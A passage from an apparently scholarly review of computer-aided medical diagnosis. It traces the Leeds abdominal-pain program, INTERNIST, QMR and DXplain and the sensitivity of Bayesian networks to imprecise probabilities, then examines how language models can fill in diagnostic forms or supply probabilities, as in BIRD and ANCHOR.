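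Some of the improvement also came from how the study defined an error. Adams and colleagues counted a case as wrong if the first doctor recorded no diagnosis, and this happened much less often once the hospitals had the system. But firm diagnoses that were wrong also fell, from 44.0% of cases to 31.3%.

The program itself did much worse than it had in Leeds. It was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases in which it gave an answer and the final diagnosis was known. Adams and colleagues thought it understandable that their results fell short of the first trial's, because registrars had examined the patients in 1971, while more junior doctors examined them in the later trial. If that is the reason, errors in the doctors' findings greatly reduced the program's accuracy, but the hospitals and the table of frequencies had also changed.

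### The Scottish result

Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested the Bayesian program CAD-A and an amended version of it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. CAD-A was right in 48% to 59% of cases, the amended version in 56% to 62%, and the clinicians in 65%. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

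That conclusion is fair for strict deference, because a clinician at one of these hospitals who always accepted the program's answer would have been wrong more often. It goes too far if applied to every use of such programs. A slightly less accurate program can still help if it errs on different patients from the clinician, and the overall accuracy figures don't show whether this one did.

Other programs for abdominal pain also did worse outside the hospitals that developed them. Liu and colleagues compared studies of many such tools using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with appendicitis divided by the odds in people without it. The ratio was 8.2 times as high in tests on new patients at the hospital that developed the tool as in tests elsewhere. A drop of that size would take a tool from correctly classifying 90% of patients with appendicitis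 and 90% of those without it to about 76% of each group.

The ratio was also three times as high when developers evaluated their own tool. Liu and colleagues analysed these factors one at a time, and developers tend to test a tool where they built it, so the two results partly overlap. The first Leeds trial had both advantages, because the developers tested their own program where they had built it.

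### Why accuracy fell

One explanation is that other hospitals see different patients. Appendicitis accounted for 28% of cases in the first Leeds trial, 15% in Sutton's and only 6% in another British trial, published in 1992. If the 28% prior is the program's only error, a patient it gives an 80% chance of appendicitis should have about a 64% chance at Sutton's hospitals and 40% in the 1992 trial. Hasman points out that these shares depend on which patients family doctors send to hospital, so they can differ between neighbouring towns. A hospital can correct this error fairly easily by counting its own diagnoses.

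Different definitions are harder to correct. Hasman reports that doctors at other hospitals interpreted the terms on the form differently, which changes the symptom frequencies and can make the program dangerous to use. Suppose the doctors at one hospital record guarding at the slightest tension, which is correct by local standards, and so find it in 80% of people with appendicitis and 40% of those with non-specific pain. The Leeds table would still give our patient 84%, when the right answer is now about 73%. Training doctors to use the Leeds definitions helps, and so does recounting the frequencies from forms that the local doctors have filled in.

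Dependence between symptoms is the most familiar objection to naive Bayes, and it probably made the program overconfident. But it is a weak explanation for the program's lower accuracy at other hospitals. Guarding and tenderness occur together in Leeds too, and the program was right 92% of the time there. Dependence could explain the decline only if it was much stronger at the other hospitals.

The mix of diseases and the way doctors use a program also change over time. Perforated ulcers, for example, became much rarer in the decades after the 1950s. Wong and colleagues describe a Scottish centre where the Leeds program at first outperformed every clinician. Over 15 years its accuracy fell from 78% to 55%, while the resident doctors' accuracy stayed level and ended up higher. One member of the original team recalls that doctors gradually stopped consulting the program about obvious cases.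 If so, the program was left with harder cases, and its accuracy would have fallen even if its numbers were correct.

In the eight-hospital study, doctors had also skipped cases they considered obvious, and adding these back raised the program's accuracy only from 68.2% to just over 70%. Skipped cases may have had a larger effect in Scotland after 15 years, but the effect would have to be many times larger to explain a fall of 23 points.

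No trial separated these causes. The program's accuracy also dropped when researchers first took it to Copenhagen, but later versions, which drew on patients from several countries, varied much less from one site to another. These results are the best evidence available, and they suggest that the trouble lay mostly in the frequencies and in how doctors recorded their findings, because the rule of calculation stayed the same while the data improved.

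### The form or the calculation?

Doctors who used the system usually did better, even where the program was mediocre. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of the earlier trials, Sutton (1989) attributed much of this benefit to structured data collection and some of it to feedback on the doctors' past decisions. Sutton wanted future work to concentrate on these rather than on the computer.

Comparing groups of doctors in the eight-hospital study gives a rough estimate of how much the form and the computer each contributed. With the paper form alone, the accuracy of the first diagnosis rose from 45.7% to 56.7%, a gain of 11 points. With the form and the computer, it reached 64.8%, about 8 points higher. When doctors also received feedback, every hospital averaged at least 68%. Adams and colleagues judged the contributions of the form and the computer about equal, whereas Wong and colleagues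 emphasise the form and the feedback. The figures are closer to Adams and colleagues' view, if the comparisons can be trusted when the groups are not known to have been randomised.

Wellwood and colleagues published a better test in 1992, a trial that randomly assigned 40 junior doctors to four groups. The doctors saw 5,193 patients. Liu and colleagues recalculated the trial's results and found no other randomised trial of how such tools affect patients with abdominal pain. The last two columns of the table give percentages of all patients.

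| What the doctors received | Appendicitis cases recognised | Patients admitted | Needless operations | Burst appendixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 43% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Form | 42% | 38% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Form and program | 48% | 39% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Form, program and monthly feedback | 46% | 34% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Only the fall in admissions was clearly more than chance, and the form alone produced most of it. Most of the improvement in recognising appendicitis also came with the form, though even that was not conclusive after allowing for differences between doctors. The program's extra 6 points are based on fewer than a hundred cases of appendicitis in each group, so they could be a real improvement or just chance.

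The trial was also a weak test of the calculation, because doctors in the group with the form and program had its output before making their diagnosis in only 39% of cases. Even a useful program would show little benefit if doctors seldom saw its output in time. The results are therefore a better guide to the effect of offering doctors the program than to what would happen if they always followed it, for which they are little help.

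Hospitals still have to pay to offer the program, and Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist was 100 to 900 times as cost-effective. Many hospitals did not keep the program for long. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, followed seven health districts in north-west England that introduced it in 1987, and only two still used it routinely after a year. Hasman says doctors stopped using it because it took five minutes per patient, which is too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 a day, and because doctors who already feel sure of a diagnosis see no reason to check it.

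### If a language model fills in the form

A language model could read the notes and complete the form in seconds, which removes the objection about time, but the problem of definitions remains. The frequencies in the Leeds table describe what trained doctors wrote after examining people, and a language model may apply a term such as "guarding" to notes where those doctors would not have used it. Switching to a new language model is therefore much like moving the program to another hospital, and accuracy can fall, as it did when Jia and colleagues switched theirs.

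The remedy is also the same. The developers should have the language model fill in forms from the notes of past patients whose final diagnoses are known, and count the frequencies from those forms. If the model records guarding too readily, the table will then reflect that. The developers would have to repeat this whenever they changed the model.

Developers can also easily copy the Leeds team's check on its items. They can have several language models, or one model run several times, complete the form from the same notes, and then rewrite or drop the items that produce different answers. Doctors should still check a sample of the answers, even where the models agree, because they may all misread a phrase in the same way.

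A language model filling in the form from finished notes cannot go back and press on the patient's abdomen to check a missing finding, as a doctor can. Suppose the notes for the patient with lower-right pain do not mention guarding. If the language model leaves the item blank, the program ignores it and gives appendicitis a probability of 58%. If it enters "absent", the probability falls to 40%. If the patient had guarding but nobody wrote it down, entering it would have given 84%. The form therefore needs a separate entry for "not recorded".

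It is unclear how much a language model would gain from the form itself. Hasman suggests that the form helped doctors because they collected more of the relevant facts, and Liu and colleagues think that having to record a diagnosis was important. A language model will nearly always give a diagnosis when asked, so it mostly wouldn't benefit from having to record one. The form could still help it collect facts if it interviews the patient and uses the form to decide what to ask. Researchers can find out with a version of the 1992 trial that compares a language model alone, the same model with the form, and the same model with both the form and the calculation. If they test only the first and the last, they may attribute an improvement to the calculation when it came from the form.

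A designer also has to decide when the language model should consult the program. If it does so only when it is unsure, it will repeat the doctors' habit of skipping the cases that seemed obvious. Hasman describes a study of residents treating fractures who were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right less than 60% of the time. It is safer to run the program on every patient with acute abdominal pain and to specify in advance when to disregard its answer. The eight patients in the first trial with unlisted conditions suggest one such rule: if the notes contain good evidence of a disease outside the program's seven, the language model should disregard the program's answer and alert a surgeon.

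## INTERNIST, QMR and DXplain: diagnostic programs for general medicine

The Leeds program chose among seven diagnoses for one complaint. Several American teams wanted a program that could diagnose any patient in internal medicine, which covers hundreds of diseases. A table like the one in Leeds, with 500 diseases and 3,550 findings, would need almost 1.8 million frequencies, and nobody could count them all. Patients in general medicine also often have several diseases at once, but the Leeds calculation assumes exactly one. The American programs therefore relied on experts' estimates and, in most cases, on scoring rules that their developers invented.

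### Rules, points and probabilities

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the early 1970s, covered only severe infections, but it became the model for many later programs. It had about 600 if-then rules, each with a "certainty factor" between −1 (certainly false) and +1 (certainly true). For example, if a patient had serious burns and a particular type of rod-shaped bacterium grew in the patient's blood, one rule gave a certainty of 0.4 that the bacterium was *Pseudomonas*. When a second rule supported the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5, MYCIN combined them as 0.4 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7. Its developers argued that Bayes' rule would require either unrealistic independence assumptions or far too many probabilities. But their formula gives too high a certainty when both rules rest on the same fact.

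INTERNIST-1, built at the University of Pittsburgh, covered more than 500 diseases. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) explain in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* how the program avoided the enormous table. Each disease had a profile that listed only the findings reported in patients with it. Each finding in a profile had an "evoking strength" from 0 to 5, which rated how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and a "frequency" from 1 to 5, which rated how often patients with the disease have the finding. A separate number, the "import", rated how much a finding needs to be explained, whatever the disease.

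The program converted these numbers into points and added them up. The table shows the score for alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking. The patient is invented, but the point values and the profile come from INTERNIST.

| Patient's finding | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Recent alcohol intake | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Spider-like blood vessels on the skin | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
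| Mallory bodies (protein clumps) in a liver biopsy | Evoking strength 3 | +20 |
| No fever | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| A finding that the disease doesn't explain | Import 3 | −10 |
| Total | | 19 |

The program used only the differences between scores. It chose a disease when its score was at least 90 points above that of the nearest competitor, slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that proves the diagnosis. Otherwise it asked more questions, and if it ran out of useful ones, it listed the candidates without choosing. Two diseases counted as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them alone. If they explained more together, the patient might have both. After choosing one disease, the program set aside the findings it explained and started again with the rest.

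Adding up evoking strengths is a mistake, however. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* points out that experts gave these numbers as overall degrees of belief, but the program used them as if each measured only how much one finding should change that belief. Suppose disease A is four times as common as disease B, and three independent findings are each twice as common in B as in A. Given just one finding, A is still twice as likely as B, so an expert would give A an evoking strength of 3 and B a 2. Given all three, the odds of A to B are 4 to 8, so B is twice as likely. INTERNIST would give A 60 points and B 30, because it counts the greater frequency of A three times.

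It also counted related findings separately. In a consultation that Miller and colleagues published, the user entered jaundice, dark urine, bilirubin in the urine and raised bilirubin in the blood. All four result from the same excess of bilirubin, a yellow pigment that the liver normally removes. The developers recognized this problem and proposed adding an intermediate state for abnormal bilirubin, much like the intermediate node that stops a Bayesian network from counting a scan twice.

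Quick Medical Reference (QMR) succeeded INTERNIST in the 1980s. It ran on desktop computers and kept the same kind of scoring. Researchers later rebuilt the knowledge base as a Bayesian network, QMR-DT. *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* reports that the network had 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows from diseases to findings. A finding therefore had about ten possible causes on average, so the network relied on the noisy-OR shortcut. Its probabilities were still rough, because tens of thousands of arrows shared only five values. *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* explains that Randolph Miller, one of INTERNIST's developers, supplied one probability for each of the five steps on the frequency scale.

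Pathfinder also used a Bayesian network, but for a much narrower field, diseases of the lymph nodes. David Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* developed the method for building it. An expert compares two easily confused diseases at a time and names only the findings that help tell them apart, and the software merges these comparisons into one network. DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s, covers a broad range of diseases, as INTERNIST did. It now has more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 findings, and its developers call its scoring "quasiprobabilistic".

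### How well they did

MYCIN did well in its small field. Eight infectious disease specialists judged treatment recommendations for ten patients, with no definitive right answer for comparison. They found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% of those from five Stanford faculty members.

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with 43 major diagnoses in total. The program got 25 right, the doctors who had treated the patients got 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal got 35. The test favoured the program because the researchers started with 42 cases and dropped the 23 that included a major disease missing from its knowledge base, which a doctor couldn't do with undiagnosed patients.

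The most common error was to attribute a finding to the wrong cause. One patient had low potassium and hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure. Low potassium can trigger this disorder, but INTERNIST's profile listed triggers and effects together, so the program treated the low potassium as explained by the disorder and never looked for its cause. A causal model could prevent this kind of mistake, but a profile that records only what tends to occur together can't.

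*Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) is the most cited comparison of the commercial programs. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases, which the researchers entered into DXplain, QMR, Iliad and Meditel. The programs got 52% to 71% of the diagnoses right. Only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses they listed were relevant, and on average they suggested fewer than half of those the experts considered reasonable. But each program suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of. An accompanying editorial, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Kassirer, 1994), gave the programs a C.

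*The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a meta-analysis of later research, found similar results. DXplain retrieved the right diagnosis 68% of the time, QMR 64% and Iliad 62%, with large differences between studies. A list on which most entries are irrelevant is useful to someone who can recognise the good ones, but it gives a doctor or a language model that wants to defer to it very little guidance on which diagnosis to accept.

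### Why doctors seldom used them

Entering a case into INTERNIST took too long. The program accepted only its own 3,550 terms, such as "abdomen pain right upper quadrant". In the published consultation, the user typed in 50 findings that were present and 15 that were absent before the program asked its first question. A typical session lasted 30 to 90 minutes, much longer than the five minutes that doctors resented spending on the Leeds program.

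The terms also left out information that a doctor would have used. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, compares two patients. One has appendicitis, with pain that began around the navel, moved to the lower right abdomen within hours and was followed by fever. The other has Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, with long-standing pain in the lower right abdomen and fever, and only later pain around the navel. INTERNIST could not represent the order of events, so the two patients' entries would differ only in whether the pain was "acute" or "chronic".

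Adding such details would have made the knowledge base even harder to build. A contributor already needed two to four weeks of full-time work to write one disease profile, and read 50 to 250 articles for it. The INTERNIST and QMR profiles took about 50 person-years. When Pople designed a successor that could represent time and severity, Jack Myers, the project's senior physician, objected that it would take a person-century to fill with data.

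*The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (Miller and Masarie, 1990) puts part of the blame on the role these programs gave the doctor. INTERNIST treated the doctor like a visitor to an oracle, who supplies the facts and then waits for the answer. QMR instead let doctors control the consultation and use the parts they found helpful.

Their criticism was fair as applied to INTERNIST, since doctors who accepted its answers in the 19 cases would have done slightly worse than the doctors who treated the patients. But doctors' reluctance to use a program is weak evidence that they would be wrong to defer to it. For example, the hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula that no clinician had been shown to outperform. Reluctance also matters less if the user is a language model, because a designer can decide what the model does with the program's output.

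Simpler programs were more widely used. Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, agreed that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, but noted that diagnostic systems as a group, many of them simple, had become ubiquitous.

### How accurate do the numbers have to be?

All these programs depended on rough estimates, and researchers disagreed about how much that mattered. In Leeds, replacing counted frequencies with doctors' estimates had made the program significantly worse. But MYCIN's developers found that changing its certainty factors made little difference.

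Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (1996). They deliberately corrupted the probabilities in three networks for liver and bile diseases. The networks covered two, three and four diseases, and the largest had 245 variables. All came from a knowledge base closely related to QMR's. A companion paper, *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 1996), gives the details and tries to explain the results.

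The researchers added random noise to three kinds of probability separately. Link probabilities give the chance that a disease causes a finding, leak probabilities give the chance that a finding appears without any of the causes in the network, and priors give the frequency of each disease. The researchers converted each probability to odds and multiplied the odds by a random factor. About two-thirds of these factors lay between 1/10 and 10 at the lowest noise level, between 1/100 and 100 at the middle level, and between 1/1,000 and 1,000 at the highest. A probability of 80% would typically end up between 29% and 98% at the lowest level, and between 4% and 99.8% at the middle level.

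They then ran simulated patients through the corrupted networks and averaged the probability assigned to the correct state of each disease, present or absent. Without noise, the networks assigned an average probability of 73% to diseases the patient had, and 97% to the absence of diseases the patient did not have. Noise lowered the overall average only modestly for its size. Errors in the links lowered it most. Errors in the leaks and priors had smaller effects until the highest noise level, where performance fell sharply. Henrion and colleagues concluded that builders of such networks should worry more about including the right diseases, findings and links than about precise probabilities.

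One explanation is that many of the correct probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, where even a large error in the odds makes little difference. Dividing the odds by ten lowers a probability of 99.9% only to 99.0%, but lowers 50% to 9%. With all the evidence available, the networks assigned the true diagnosis an average probability of 98%, so such errors would have had little effect for most patients. They can matter more for patients who have had only a few tests, whose probabilities are often further from 0% or 100%.

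Random errors also tend to cancel. Suppose a patient has ten independent findings that together leave the probability of a disease at 50%, which is odds of 1. Suppose also that each of the ten likelihood ratios in the network is off by a factor of 1.5, and is too high or too low at random. About two times in three, at most six of the ten errors go in the same direction. No more than two errors then remain after the rest cancel, so the odds are off by at most a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, and the probability stays between 31% and 69%. But if all ten ratios are too high, the odds are off by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the network gives a probability of 98%.

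The difference widens with more findings. Going from ten findings to twenty doubles the number of uncancelled errors if the errors all point the same way, but typically raises it by only about 40% if they are random.

Even random errors do not cancel completely. Noise in the link probabilities made the networks miss more diseases but had no detectable effect on false alarms. An error can at most double a link probability of 50%, but it can also reduce that probability to almost zero, so on average the noise weakens the evidence for a disease.

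### The objections

Real errors are often systematic. A doctor who thinks of the textbook case will overestimate the frequency of many symptoms at once, and a language model that supplies every number may make the same kind of error throughout. In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, Onisko and Druzdzel (2024) therefore tested biased as well as random noise on eight medical networks. Overconfident noise made the smallest probabilities smaller and the largest ones larger, and underconfident noise did the reverse.

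Underconfidence reduced accuracy the most, random noise less, and overconfidence very little. This is consistent with the calculation above because Onisko and Druzdzel counted only how often the most probable diagnosis was right. Exaggerating the probabilities usually leaves the same disease ranked first, but it can still raise a probability from 50% to 98%, past a surgeon's threshold of 80%.

The measure that Pradhan and colleagues used also penalizes errors too little. Henrion and colleagues give an example in which 70% of patients with certain findings have the disease. System A always gives a probability of 70%. System B gives 100% half the time and 40% the other half, at random. Both assign the true answer an average probability of 58% (the paper has 56%, an arithmetic error). They conclude from this that random errors of this kind don't matter on average.

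The difference between the two systems matters to patients. If the threshold for treatment is 50%, system A leads to treatment for everyone in the group, while B leaves half of them untreated for no reason. The Brier score does reflect this difference, at 0.21 for A and a worse 0.30 for B. Exaggeration can even raise the average probability of the truth, since a system that always gave 100% would score 70%. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that honest probabilities don't always get the best score on their measure.

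Onisko and Druzdzel repeated the experiment on Hepar II, a network for eleven liver diseases, and showed that the average probability given to the true diagnosis can be misleading. It rose as they added noise, but the order of the most probable diseases changed for individual patients. Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, also objected to using the average. They tested three networks for diagnosing faults in aircraft systems and found some more sensitive than earlier work had suggested.

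Another weakness is that Pradhan and colleagues generated their simulated patients from the original network, which made its probabilities correct by construction. The experiment measures the effect of changing those probabilities, but it can't show whether they described real patients. Onisko and Druzdzel improved on this by using real patient records, but they too treated the uncorrupted network as the best possible.

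Their results give more reason for caution than those of Pradhan and colleagues but do not refute them. Accuracy stayed almost the same when the noise typically changed the odds by a factor of less than about 1.6, and fell steadily as the noise increased beyond that.

Rounding small probabilities to zero can make a diagnostic network much less accurate. In an earlier paper, *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy of Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Onisko and Druzdzel rounded all the probabilities in Hepar II. The network diagnosed 59.5% of patients correctly when they rounded to the nearest hundredth, but only 29.5% when they rounded to the nearest tenth. Accuracy fell because 19% of the probabilities had become zero, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. When the researchers replaced the zeros with very small probabilities, accuracy recovered to 58.2%. Anyone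 who asks an expert or a language model for such probabilities should therefore accept zero only for events that are impossible.

### DXplain against GPT-4 and Gemini

DXplain is still in use, so researchers could compare it directly with language models. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model for Clinical Diagnoses* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) tested it against GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases based on real patients. As far as the researchers could tell, the cases had never been published, so the language models should not have seen them in training. Each system listed 25 possible diagnoses.

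The language models read the case as written. For DXplain, three doctors marked the findings in each case, and two of the researchers took every finding that at least two doctors had marked and translated it into the program's vocabulary. None of them knew the diagnosis. The table shows how many of the 36 correct diagnoses each system listed when DXplain received all the findings.

| | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
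|---|---|---|---|
| Without laboratory results: anywhere on the list | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| Without laboratory results: in the top five | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| With laboratory results: anywhere on the list | 26 | 23 | 21 |
| With laboratory results: in the top five | 14 | 13 | 8 |

DXplain came first or tied for first in every row, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The study also didn't test an explicit model working alone, because doctors had read the cases for DXplain. The researchers came from the laboratory that develops DXplain, and its knowledge base happened to include all 36 diseases. The result shows that a program of this kind, with careful human readers, could match the language models of early 2024, but not that it was better.

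The doctors' markings show how much the input can depend on the reader. The three doctors mostly agreed on what counted as a finding, but they disagreed about which findings were relevant to the diagnosis. Of the findings that any of them picked as relevant, only 20% were picked by all three, and half were picked by only one doctor. Giving DXplain only the relevant findings lowered its total from 26 to 23 with laboratory results, and from 20 to 18 without. It therefore seems safer for a language model that reads cases for an explicit model to pass on every finding than to select the relevant ones.

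The systems also missed different cases. Across all versions of the test, DXplain listed the right diagnosis in 27 of the 36 cases, and at least one language model listed it in six of the other nine, so the three systems together covered 33. But someone using all three would have to find the right diagnosis among as many as 75 suggestions.

Feldman and colleagues could explain several of DXplain's failures. In one, the program's profile of a blood disorder lacked an abnormal protein that the patient had. In another, the program counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against a tear in the aorta. DXplain's developers can correct both entries, but when GPT-4 leaves out a diagnosis, there is no single entry to correct. Feldman and colleagues also report preliminary work in which a language model extracted findings and translated them into DXplain's terms, which would remove most of the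 labour that discouraged doctors.

### Word counts against small language models

In their word-count experiment, Jia and colleagues also found that an explicit method and a language model can be about equally accurate while solving different cases. Naive Bayes answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, and the small language model OLMo 7B answered 44.1% correctly. Both were right on 24.8% of the questions, slightly more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. Naive Bayes alone was right on 21.9%, and OLMo alone on 19.3%.

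A perfect way of choosing between them would therefore have been right 66% of the time. The simple combination Jia and colleagues tried was right only 47.3% of the time, barely better than naive Bayes alone. On a different collection of text, an older language model, LLaMA 65B, scored 47.0%, naive Bayes 44.5% and the combination 50.8%. As with the research-paper predictor that Wang and Vemuri studied, it was much easier to show that the two methods make different errors than to tell which was right in a given case.

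Agreement between Naive Bayes and OLMo was more useful. They chose the same answer on 38% of the questions, and that answer was right 65% of the time. A system could order another test or ask a doctor when the two disagree, even if it has no rule for choosing between their answers.

### Newer models on staged cases

Language models have improved so much since then that neither comparison shows what current ones can do. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, April 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages. They first had to list the possible diseases, then choose tests, give a final diagnosis and plan the treatment.

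According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, all the language models tested gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they often failed more than 80% of the time on the early questions about possible diseases. Rao and colleagues concluded that language models settle on a single answer too soon, while doctors keep several possibilities open.

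The scoring makes that conclusion hard to support. A model got credit for a question only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a question has ten options and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole question right only 20% of the time. It would fail the other 80% even if it nearly always listed the disease the patient had. The same failure rate could come from leaving out correct diseases or from adding incorrect ones.

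The researchers also switched off the models' optional reasoning settings and did not test any doctors for comparison. But the cases are publicly available, so some models may have seen them in training. The results may therefore overstate the models' ability on final diagnoses and understate it on the early questions.

The newer models' accuracy gives doctors less reason to pass a finished set of notes to an older program like DXplain just to name the disease. Early in a case, though, the doctor has to decide which tests to order while several diseases are still possible, and for that decision the probabilities matter as much as the ranking. Researchers could test whether an explicit model helps then by asking language models for the probability of each disease at every stage, running an explicit model on the same findings, and comparing the Brier scores.

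## When the language model supplies the numbers

Writing the disease profiles for INTERNIST and QMR took about 50 person-years. A language model can supply the numbers for such profiles far faster, and developers without patient records to count are starting to use language models for this. Saley and colleagues did so for their diagnostic network, and Kesmen and colleagues do it for MOBAYES when they lack labelled cases. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) proposes the same for planning health services, where a network of only eight variables needs 99 numbers. The paper describes the result as a first pass that doesn't replace data.

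Statisticians call numbers "elicited" when they come from asking someone instead of counting. The Leeds program did worse with frequencies elicited from clinicians than with counted ones, and a language model's numbers could be just as poor.

### BIRD: a network fitted to a language model's opinions

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BIRD*, describe a system for choosing between two outcomes, such as whether or not to build a charging station for electric cars at a given location. It works in four steps:

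1. The language model writes ten sentences for each outcome about situations that would make it more likely, then condenses them into factors with possible values, such as "traffic: busy or quiet". It also judges which outcome each value favours, and BIRD drops any factor that makes no difference.
2. BIRD draws 128 random combinations in which every factor has a value. The language model rates each one on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and BIRD turns the words into fixed percentages.
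3. Each factor value gets its own probability, which starts at 75% if the value favours the outcome, 50% if it is neutral and 25% if it favours the other outcome. A fitting procedure then adjusts these probabilities to reproduce the 128 ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for changing which outcome a value favours.
4. Given a particular case, the language model picks out the factor values that the description implies, and the network calculates the answer.

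The language model sees only the general question until the last step, so the details of a case can't influence which factors it considers. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the fitted probabilities for the values in a case, the network's answer is

p = (p₁ × p₂ × …) / (p₁ × p₂ × … + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …)

This is the same as starting from even odds and multiplying by the odds for each factor. Suppose a busy road has a fitted probability of 80%. The other factor is the power supply, which has a fitted probability of 70% if it is good and 30% if it is poor. A site on a busy road then gets 90% with a good supply and 63% with a poor one. If the description doesn't mention the supply, BIRD treats both values as equally likely and gives the average, 77%.

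To test the probabilities, Feng and colleagues used 350 pairs of conditions from a set of everyday choices. Both conditions in a pair favoured the same outcome, and crowd workers judged which favoured it more strongly, or whether they were equal. Each method gave every condition a probability without seeing the other one in the pair, and its score was roughly the share of pairs where its probabilities matched the workers' judgment. BIRD scored 0.59 with Llama 3.1 70B. The same language model scored 0.30, slightly worse than random guessing, when it stated the probabilities directly. One likely reason is that language models often give two different cases the same round number.

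Most of this gain came from breaking the question into factors and combining them by a fixed rule, not from the fitting, much as Dawes's equations worked with crude weights. BIRD still scored 0.57 with its starting values of 75%, 50% and 25% unchanged.

The fitting mattered more when BIRD had to choose between the two outcomes. On three sets of such choices, the fitting raised accuracy with Llama 3.1 by about 6 to 9 percentage points. But BIRD with the fitting was less than 2 points more accurate than Llama 3.1 reasoning step by step and answering directly. With the older Llama 2, BIRD did worse than direct answers on two of the three sets.

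### ANCHOR and the limits of the benchmarks

BIRD can't answer when a case matches none of its factors. Adding factors helps, but many of them will overlap, and the formula then counts the same evidence more than once. *ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Its system generates many more factors and groups them by theme, so it can quickly find those relevant to a case. It then runs two calculations, one with naive Bayes and one with a network in which related factors share a hidden cause, and takes a weighted average of the results.

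On a similar test of everyday choices, ANCHOR scored 0.61 and BIRD 0.53 with the same language model, Qwen2.5 72B. ANCHOR found a match in nearly every case, while BIRD's original matching step found one in 88% of cases. ANCHOR also beat BIRD on six other sets of questions, four of them about whether a document supports a claim. But a better language model sometimes outperformed the network. On a set of planning questions, the much larger DeepSeek-V3 chose correctly 85% of the time by answering directly, compared with 76% for ANCHOR.

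None of these benchmarks includes an outcome that occurs with a known frequency. A system could move all its probabilities halfway towards 50% and still rank every pair the same way, so a good score doesn't show that events it calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. The tests also contain no patients followed to a diagnosis.

That matters because ANCHOR's naive Bayes calculation assumes that the two outcomes are equally likely to begin with. The language model states the probability of an outcome given each factor alone, and ANCHOR multiplies the resulting odds. The woman with the ovarian tumour had a prior probability of cancer of 10%. The correct probability is 40% given only the suspicious scan, and 25% given only the raised blood test. A language model that gave both figures correctly would supply odds of 2/3 and 1/3, and multiplying them gives 2/9, or 18%. The right answer is 67%. INTERNIST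 had the same flaw, because it added up evoking strengths that each already included how rare the disease is. BIRD uses the same formula, but fitting the numbers to ratings of whole combinations can partly correct the error.

Qiu and colleagues warn that the language model can invent false structure that carries over into the network, and that answering more cases may mean giving confident wrong answers instead of "unknown". They recommend human oversight and regular audits.

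### Elicited tables compared with published ones

For *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) took 80 published Bayesian networks from fields including medicine, engineering and business, kept the variables and arrows, and had language models fill in the probability tables. They could then compare each probability the models gave with the published one.

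Their error measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true probability of a yes-or-no event is p and the estimate is q, it is

p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The error in a language model's estimate can be measured in bits as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probability and the estimate. The error is zero if the two agree, and very large if the estimate nearly rules out something that does happen. When the true probability is 20%, an estimate of 10% has an error of 0.06 and an estimate of 1% has an error of 0.62. An estimate of 50% has an error of 0.28, so admitting ignorance can be much better than making a confident guess.

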